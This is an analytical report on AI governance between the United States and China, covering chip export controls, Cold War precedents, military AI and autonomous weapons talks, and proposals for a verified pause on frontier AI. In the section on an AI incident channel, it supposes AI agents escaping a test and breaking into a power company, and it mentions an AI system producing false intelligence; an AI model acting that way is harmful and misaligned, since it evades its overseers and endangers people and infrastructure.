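Withholding finished chips hurts a buyer quickly but leaves it free to make its own. Withholding chipmaking tools and memory limits what the buyer can make, though the effect takes longer. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. TSMC obeys partly because its factories depend on American tools.

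China can retaliate with its own export controls. In December 2024 it responded to tighter chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

### Four years of reversals

Security concerns drove the first controls, but trade talks and company revenue have mattered more since 2025.

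| Date | Change in US policy | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to send China the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Security |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply | Security |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more tools added | Security |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up licensing for most of the world | Security |
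| May 2025 | Government says it will not enforce that rule | Protests from industry and allies |
| August 2025 | Nvidia may sell its weaker H20 chip to China for 15 per cent of the revenue | Trade bargaining and revenue |

The sharpest reversals concerned the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January instead of presuming refusal. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity that American customers received, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 per cent tariff. Some of these conditions addressed security,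 but the threat had not changed since 2022, so trade bargaining and revenue explain the decision better than security does.

Nvidia passed on edits to the conditions from two of the buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes the summary. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. By the end of May, it had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

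Beijing then held up the H200 chips. In July a US Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China began admitting some in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China, but did not explain why.

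The day before, the Commerce Department had released a rule on another source of compute, foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre anywhere that the supplier knows will provide companies based in China or other restricted countries with more computing power than about 750 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences too, and that data centres already serving companies from restricted countries have 90 days to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also cover chips a data centre installed years before it started renting to such companies.

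Security officials drove this change, over resistance inside the government. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite sources who said that Trump had approved new curbs three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled them. In the end the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Republicans' recent loss in the midterm elections helped the security officials, as did Huang's resignation in a scandal over his ties to a former executive of a Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling. The company denies wrongdoing.

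The trade motive soon returned. Trump helped Huang get his job back on 23 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump also raised the possibility of letting China buy Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips two or three years from now, after newer chips have overtaken them.

### What the controls have achieved

No government publishes a count of China's AI chips, so the best figures are estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A German investors' article, *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), reports several of them. By these estimates, China was on course to have computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2026, about 23 per cent of it abroad, and would have added the equivalent of another 1.3 million in 2027. Remote access would have supplied about half of that increase. One of the institute's experts thinks the November rule might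 halve remote access.

If the rule prevents half of the new renting, China loses the equivalent of about 325,000 of an expected 3 million chips by the end of 2027. If it halves all renting, China loses about 500,000. These losses would lower the total by 11 to 17 per cent, or three to five months of growth at the expected pace. That is a substantial delay if, as Amodei says, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The delay depends on enforcement, and the department that will decide on licences recently stalled the rule.

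The institute also forecast that smuggling would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). On the same total, that is about 210,000 H100 equivalents. It forecast that renting, which was mostly legal, would supply more than four times as much, so Washington had for years left open the larger gap in the controls.

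Prices suggest a real shortage. *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* (Sen) cites a Reuters report that by late October a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in China, roughly triple the price a year earlier. Beijing's import limits contributed to the increase, so it cannot all be attributed to American controls. Reuters also reported that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or only $4,000 per chip if spread over 600,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the count is too high.

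Weak sales of licensed chips therefore reflect Beijing's policy more than a lack of demand. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product, worth over $35 billion. Chinese chipmakers have gained from the protection that Beijing's policy gives them. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, but domestic supply remains tight.

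### A longer lead or a stronger competitor

Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Amodei argues the opposite, that selling chips would boost China's industry, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called controls on chipmaking equipment crucial to the American lead, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

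The disagreement is largely about what limits Chinese chip production. Chinese companies are short of chips, so Huawei can probably sell whatever it makes. Its output depends more on its supply of machines and memory than on the extra customers that a ban on Nvidia's chips would bring. For the next few years, controls on chipmaking machines probably slow China's replacement of foreign chips more than controls on chips speed it up. Over a longer period Huang's argument is stronger, because a guaranteed market makes it worthwhile to invest in replacing the foreign machines as well.

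Beijing's behaviour also weakens his case. China has turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell, because it does not want to be dependent. A seller that openly says a sale is meant to create dependence gives the buyer a good reason to refuse.

The November rule may not cost Nvidia much. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a bank's forecast that the rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, however, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

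The controls have also strained relations with China, though less than one might expect. China's commerce ministry said that the November rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the two countries' first official dialogue on AI safety. Yet the leaders met in Shenzhen that week and, by China's account, pledged more cooperation on AI. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only until 27 January, so the ban remains a threat.

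### How CoCom wore down

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1950, its members, eventually seventeen, kept common lists of restricted goods, and any one of them could block an exception. CoCom had no treaty or penalties, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

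CoCom's members never had an equal interest in restricting exports. Western Europe had more trade with the East to lose, and a supplier that sold a restricted machine kept all the profit while its allies shared the risk. During the Korean War the United States obtained stricter controls on exports to China than to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and most of the others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade European companies to use American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months. In the same period a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The allies discovered the sales only years later. CoCom dissolved in 1994,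 after the Soviet threat had disappeared. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member decides for itself what to export.

The chip controls need fewer governments to cooperate, and American tools give Washington more leverage over TSMC and ASML than it had over the pipeline suppliers. But the commercial loss is larger. China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales by value in the first half of 2024. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on tools in 2023, months after the United States had done so and following American pressure. Southeast Asian governments, which now stand to lose data-centre business, had no part in the decision. Officials within a single supplier government can also disagree. While other officials pressed for tighter controls, the head of export controls at the Commerce Department urged his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according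 to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### Offering the follower a share

A leader can also reward a follower for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), takes its model from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps states use nuclear technology safely.

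By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. States without the bomb objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots, and several could have built one within a decade. The superpowers therefore added a promise, in Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, that members would share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible. Under Article III, states without the bomb accept inspections. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

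It is uncertain how much of this the bargain achieved, because American alliances also protected many of the states that went without nuclear weapons. Some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers improved the bargain by requiring recipients to join a non-proliferation agreement.

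Stafford and Trager apply the same logic to two states developing AI. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. If both have a discovery, each gets half its value, but if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of it. At some unpredictable point, a discovery produces transformative AI, which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing.

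The follower saves the cost of research, receives technology the leader has already tested, and suffers fewer accidents, but it gives up its chance of winning. That chance is smaller the further behind it is, so a follower accepts only if it is far behind. The leader gives up exclusive use of its older discoveries in exchange for certain victory and fewer accidents. Certain victory is worth most to the leader when the follower is close, so a leader that is far ahead may prefer to share nothing.

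In one of their examples, the discount factor is 0.95 and sharing a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period, a present value of about 8.6. The winner of the race gets 1 a period and the loser gets −4, a difference worth 100 when the race ends, so even a small risk of being overtaken can justify sharing. If the follower is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If the loser gets −1 a period instead of −4, the leader has too little to fear from being overtaken and refuses the deal however far ahead it is.

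The offer fails in other circumstances too. If ordinary AI discoveries are very valuable, the follower wants to make its own and the leader wants to keep its own, so no gap between them is acceptable to both. If the breakthrough is likely to come soon, a follower that can research in secret may gamble on reaching it first, and a leader that expects this will not share its knowledge. If the breakthrough is distant or accidents would be very damaging, a deal can hold even though the leader cannot see the follower's research. Paying cash instead of sharing knowledge often works poorly, because the gap widens until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will not agree to the deal.

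The model assumes that a follower that has stopped research can resume at full speed. But its scientists would find other work and its factories would close, so its threat to resume would weaken and the leader would be freer to cheat. The same worry helps to explain why Beijing protects its chipmakers from the H200, since a country that lets its own industry decline has little leverage if the foreign supply stops. A government may also refuse to concede a decisive technology on any terms, whereas the states that gave up nuclear weapons conceded a weapon their rivals already had.

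When Washington licensed sales of the older H200 chip to China, it asked in return for a 25 per cent tariff and checks on buyers, but not for limits on what Chinese developers build. An offer like Stafford and Trager's would instead tie the chips to such limits, and would therefore need a way to check compliance, perhaps by counting chips. It would also need export controls, because China would have no reason to accept limits in exchange for chips it could rent or smuggle anyway.

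## Military AI: human control without inspection

A government can estimate how many chips a rival owns, but it cannot easily tell whether a person controls when the rival's weapons fire. The United States and China have nevertheless given each other assurances about human control of AI. More than a hundred countries are also discussing rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, but neither effort provides for inspections.

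### Two governments' accounts

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments published the sentence, so neither could later dispute the wording.

Their accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 also largely match. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same two decisions in *Urgent* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", President Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept calling it AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify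 using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The November 2026 agreement on military AI is much less certain. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads American dealings with China, described the result in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving three versions. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while under the third a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines.

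China's account of the meeting is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not mention military use. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters the leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", which gives Bessent's account some support on the American side. Beijing's silence is not a denial, but Washington would find it hard to accuse China of breaking a promise that only American officials have described.

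The two governments also count their meetings differently. China's commerce ministry said they had held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, called the November meeting the first. On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that the United States had established the dialogue and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious that day, describing technical-level conversations and saying "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

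United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, then reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. Neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that it took place or said what it produced.

### What a warning can achieve

The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that they have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. They may help if the two countries are in an assurance game, but not in a prisoners' dilemma.

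The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian one. American carrier aircraft took off to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying towards a war zone. The message required little of the United States and removed one possible reason for a Soviet response.

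The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further and regulated conduct. American and Soviet warships had often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other. The two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. Each captain could see whether the other was keeping the promise, and officers met every year to discuss complaints. Neither navy had to give up a ship or admit an inspector. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach where states cannot check what a rival possesses.

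Talking has not always changed behaviour. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, but WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen Democratic emails until the vote. These arrangements also fail when one side refuses to take part. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The same year, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement.

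An AI channel could be most useful after accidents like those that American developers disclosed in 2026. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect the US government. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. A call from Washington denying it would not change that estimate, because Washington would also deny a deliberate attack. But suppose Washington also supplies technical records, which it can always do after a real accident but could forge convincingly after a deliberate attack only one time in five. Beijing's estimate would then fall to about 8 per cent. The two governments would therefore gain more from agreeing in advance on which records to exchange than from installing another telephone line.

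They have reason to try, since neither country gains if the other misjudges an emergency involving AI agents that nobody can control or the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover both issues, according to Yeni Şafak.

### Checking who made the decision

A promise to keep humans involved is much harder to check than a promise about how ships behave. A remotely piloted drone may look identical to one that picks its own targets, and an army can turn one into the other by changing the software. Officers give their approval inside a command post, and the records stay on secret networks. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot show who or what decided to fire it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

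Inspectors could in principle examine the software and records, but they would also learn how an army identifies its targets, how fast it reacts and how an enemy might deceive it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would be severe. The inspectors could also confirm only how the system worked on the day they visited.

Outsiders can misjudge even a nuclear command system for years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker had to give final approval. American experts learned of the system only in the early 1990s, and some still wondered whether it could work without the officers.

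Proof that a person was involved might not show much about human control either. An officer who has to approve 300 computer-selected targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that five American missiles were approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He doubted the computer partly because he expected a real attack to use many more missiles, but an officer who trusted it would have been just as involved.

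AI can also mislead the people who make the decision. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during an American military operation against Iran, the United States and China came close to war because of false intelligence that an AI system had produced. A rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented this, because people would have ordered any attack.

Leaders are more tempted to remove people from some decisions than from others. They rarely want a machine to launch nuclear weapons by itself, so the 2024 promise required little of either side, which is why it will probably last. On a battlefield, however, an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that needs permission to attack is then useless. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries.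 In September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

An army could require human control of its AI in peacetime and drop the requirement once fighting began. Its enemy might suspect the change from the speed of the attacks, but could hardly risk waiting for proof before doing the same. A national law might make it harder for the United States to drop the requirement. Frudd mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in the use of military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

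### The consensus rule in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The general laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore doubts that commanders can always obey these laws when using such weapons. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable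 or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

About 100 countries want binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. China has taken a position between them. In 2018 it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. In 2022 it defined unacceptable weapons narrowly, including only weapons that nobody could stop once they were activated. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would barely restrict them. Ukraine relies heavily on drones against Russia, yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

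The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. Some official sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, according to InfoCom, a Greek news site. In the end, the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding.

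*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts can now draft a whole instrument instead of listing what one might contain, but any of the same opponents can still refuse to be bound in 2028.

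Requiring consensus does not always prevent a strong rule. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. Armies had much less use for these lasers than they have for autonomous weapons, because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and did not want their own blinded.

### Two treaties on landmines

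The states that want binding rules could write a treaty among themselves. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, supported a call for negotiations. States wrote such a treaty on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, so that case can be used to compare a weak agreement that includes the main military powers with a strong one that does not.

The CCW's parties agreed on the weak text in May 1996. Their amended protocol still allows anti-personnel mines, but armies must make them detectable and must mark and fence minefields unless the mines disable themselves. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. Many governments found this inadequate, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban. They finished it in less than a year. The Ottawa Convention forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel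 mines. It opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999, without the United States, Russia or China.

The stronger treaty achieved more. Its parties have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and similar explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though the end of several wars helped, and newer wars have since pushed the number up. The ban may have influenced some states that did not join. The United States had largely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, but it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has been a party to the weaker protocol since 2005 but has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

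Russia's invasion also made the ban a greater military risk for its neighbours. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and that their forces needed more freedom of choice. Finland announced on 1 April that it planned to leave too. Its government saw no immediate military threat, but it considered Russia a long-term danger and wanted more ways to prepare.

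| Country | Joined | Parliamentary vote in 2025 | Notified the UN | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 16 April | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 8 May | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 19 June | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 25 June (lower house) | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

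Under Article 20 of the mine ban convention, a country that leaves must explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, then wait six months. If it is at war at that point, it remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine, which could not leave because it was at war, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. The convention does not provide for suspension, and several parties objected. Article 20 keeps a country from leaving when mines would be most useful to it, but it also gives a threatened country a reason to leave while still at peace.

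Five of the 166 parties had left by the time Poland's withdrawal took effect. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed, and its foreign minister warned that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. Most of the other remaining members have no comparable enemy next door, so they give up less by staying. The five left because they wanted the same options as Russia, which is outside the treaty, and no number of distant members could make up for its absence. They were not seeking an advantage over the countries that kept the ban, so strictly speaking they did not defect.

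A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same difficulty sooner. Mines are a secondary weapon for most armies, whereas a drone may need autonomy to work when the enemy is jamming its signals. Finland had destroyed about a million mines as a party to the mine ban treaty, so it had to rebuild its stocks after deciding to leave. A country that gave up autonomous weapons could keep its remotely piloted drones and convert some of them with new software, perhaps within days. Its neighbours would know this and might hesitate to rely on its promise.

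Such a treaty could still discourage exports, deter some manufacturers and banks, and make other governments justify what they use, but its members would have to accept that their most dangerous rivals might ignore it. A weaker text under the CCW would cover more of the leading armies, but they would probably agree only to what they already do. The mine treaties suggest that the stronger text is worth having even without the great powers, provided its members can accept the military disadvantage. States can also pursue both, since most members of the Ottawa Convention also belong to the CCW.

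The United States, Russia and China might accept more limits if the rules covered conduct that others can see. For example, they could agree to keep all armed drones a certain distance from each other's warships or nuclear bases. A ship's radar could detect a breach without anyone having to determine whether a person or a program was flying the drone.

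## A verified pause between the United States and China

Two detailed proposals would have the United States and China stop making AI more capable and let each other check that they had stopped. Both aim to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every intellectual task, until developers know how to control it. Neither is government policy, and the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two countries announced in 2026 do not limit what either country builds.

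### A draft treaty and Plan A

The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that might halt the most advanced AI development for decades. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be reason enough to stop.

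The draft prohibits training any new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and a tenth of the threshold above which the EU presumes a model is among the most advanced. Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs need no permission.

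Limits on computing power alone would not be enough, because each year developers need only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability. At that pace, in about four years a training run of 10^22 operations could match one that takes 10^24 today, and inspectors would not detect it. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and owners could not scrap even broken ones without supervision.

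The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but both countries would also gather their own intelligence. States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, the parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its work. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the two countries alone, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

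The second proposal, Plan A, would allow more AI development. It comes from *AI 2040*, a fictional history of the years to 2040 that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the two governments make a deal in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial account on LessWrong, all training of new models stops at first while they negotiate rules. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. In 2035, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, the countries pause for five years and use those systems to study how to align more powerful ones.

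Both countries would control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and gather them in data centres open to the other's auditors. Companies would have to publish their algorithms but not their model weights, which a secret project could use. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, calls other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

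The AI Futures Project and Scher and colleagues disagree mainly about how long a pause can last. The AI Futures Project fears that a long pause would collapse and lead to a worse race. Alexander points out that the START limits on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. Scher and colleagues reply that five years might not be enough to solve the problem, and that governments can shorten a long pause more easily than they can undo a mistake.

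### If the leader stops alone

In a working paper, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to estimate how long such a pause could hold. Some of the model's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements and others are Gan's own assumptions, so its dates are illustrations and not forecasts.

Suppose the leader halts and the follower carries on. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, a, every month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge, also closes a share δ of the remaining gap, G, every month. The gap therefore shrinks at the rate a + δG. If it starts at G₀, then after t months it is:

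G = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting G to zero gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

For example, suppose the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, δ is 13.3 per cent, and the gap is 29.5 points. Diffusion at first adds another 3.9 points a month, so the follower gains 4.9 points a month in total. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But the paused leader produces nothing new to learn from, so diffusion slows as the gap closes. After six months the follower has gained about 20 points and is gaining only 2.2 a month. The last 9 points take another six months, so the follower needs twelve months to close what began as a six-month lead.

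If the follower relied only on its own research, the same lead would last six months. The result therefore depends on how much the follower learns from the leader, which nobody has measured. Gan took the twelve-month figure from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion would produce it. In the full version of the model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, diffusion would have to account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

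In the full model, the leader can extend the twelve months to 14.9 by halving diffusion, for instance through better protection of trade secrets. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, extends them to 13.5.

In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause by the leading country alone cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If both countries pause for twelve months, the chance falls only slightly further, to 27 per cent. But a joint pause can last longer, and a two-year one cuts the chance to 7 per cent. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to reach expert-level AI somehow ends the danger from the other's programme too. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 per cent with a two-year joint pause.

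### If both stop

In a joint pause, each country can cheat by continuing in secret. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both hold back | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0.6 |

To get these figures, Gan values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. The two countries split the 4 equally unless one wins. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Gan subtracts 0.8 for racing and 0.2 for pausing, so mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values for survival and control.

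Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoners' dilemma. With monitoring, a country that cheats may be caught while the other still has time to restart its own programme, and both then race. If q is the chance of such timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Restraint is worth 2.5, so it is the better choice if q is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. This threshold is (T − C)/(T − R), as in the repeated game, with q in place of d^k.

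The chance of timely detection depends on the response window, w, and on the intensity of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that monitors would detect an active cheat. With a twelve-month window, 32 per cent requires an m of 0.032, or one detection every 31 months. Each unit of m costs each country 27, so this much monitoring costs 0.86. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so both countries would pay. In general, a pause can hold only if, for each country:

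ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w ≤ (C − R)/27

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most the country would be willing to buy.

Under deterrence in this sense, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To keep a rival's chance of success to 10 per cent or less, a government would need six times as much monitoring. That would cost 5.2, more than three times what the government gains from restraint. Even when the condition holds, each country will still race if it expects the other to.

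### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, but a country that starts cheating later still has more computing power to use. The time needed to close the gap between the two countries therefore falls, even though the gap stays the same.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of monitoring | Cost at half the price |
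|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
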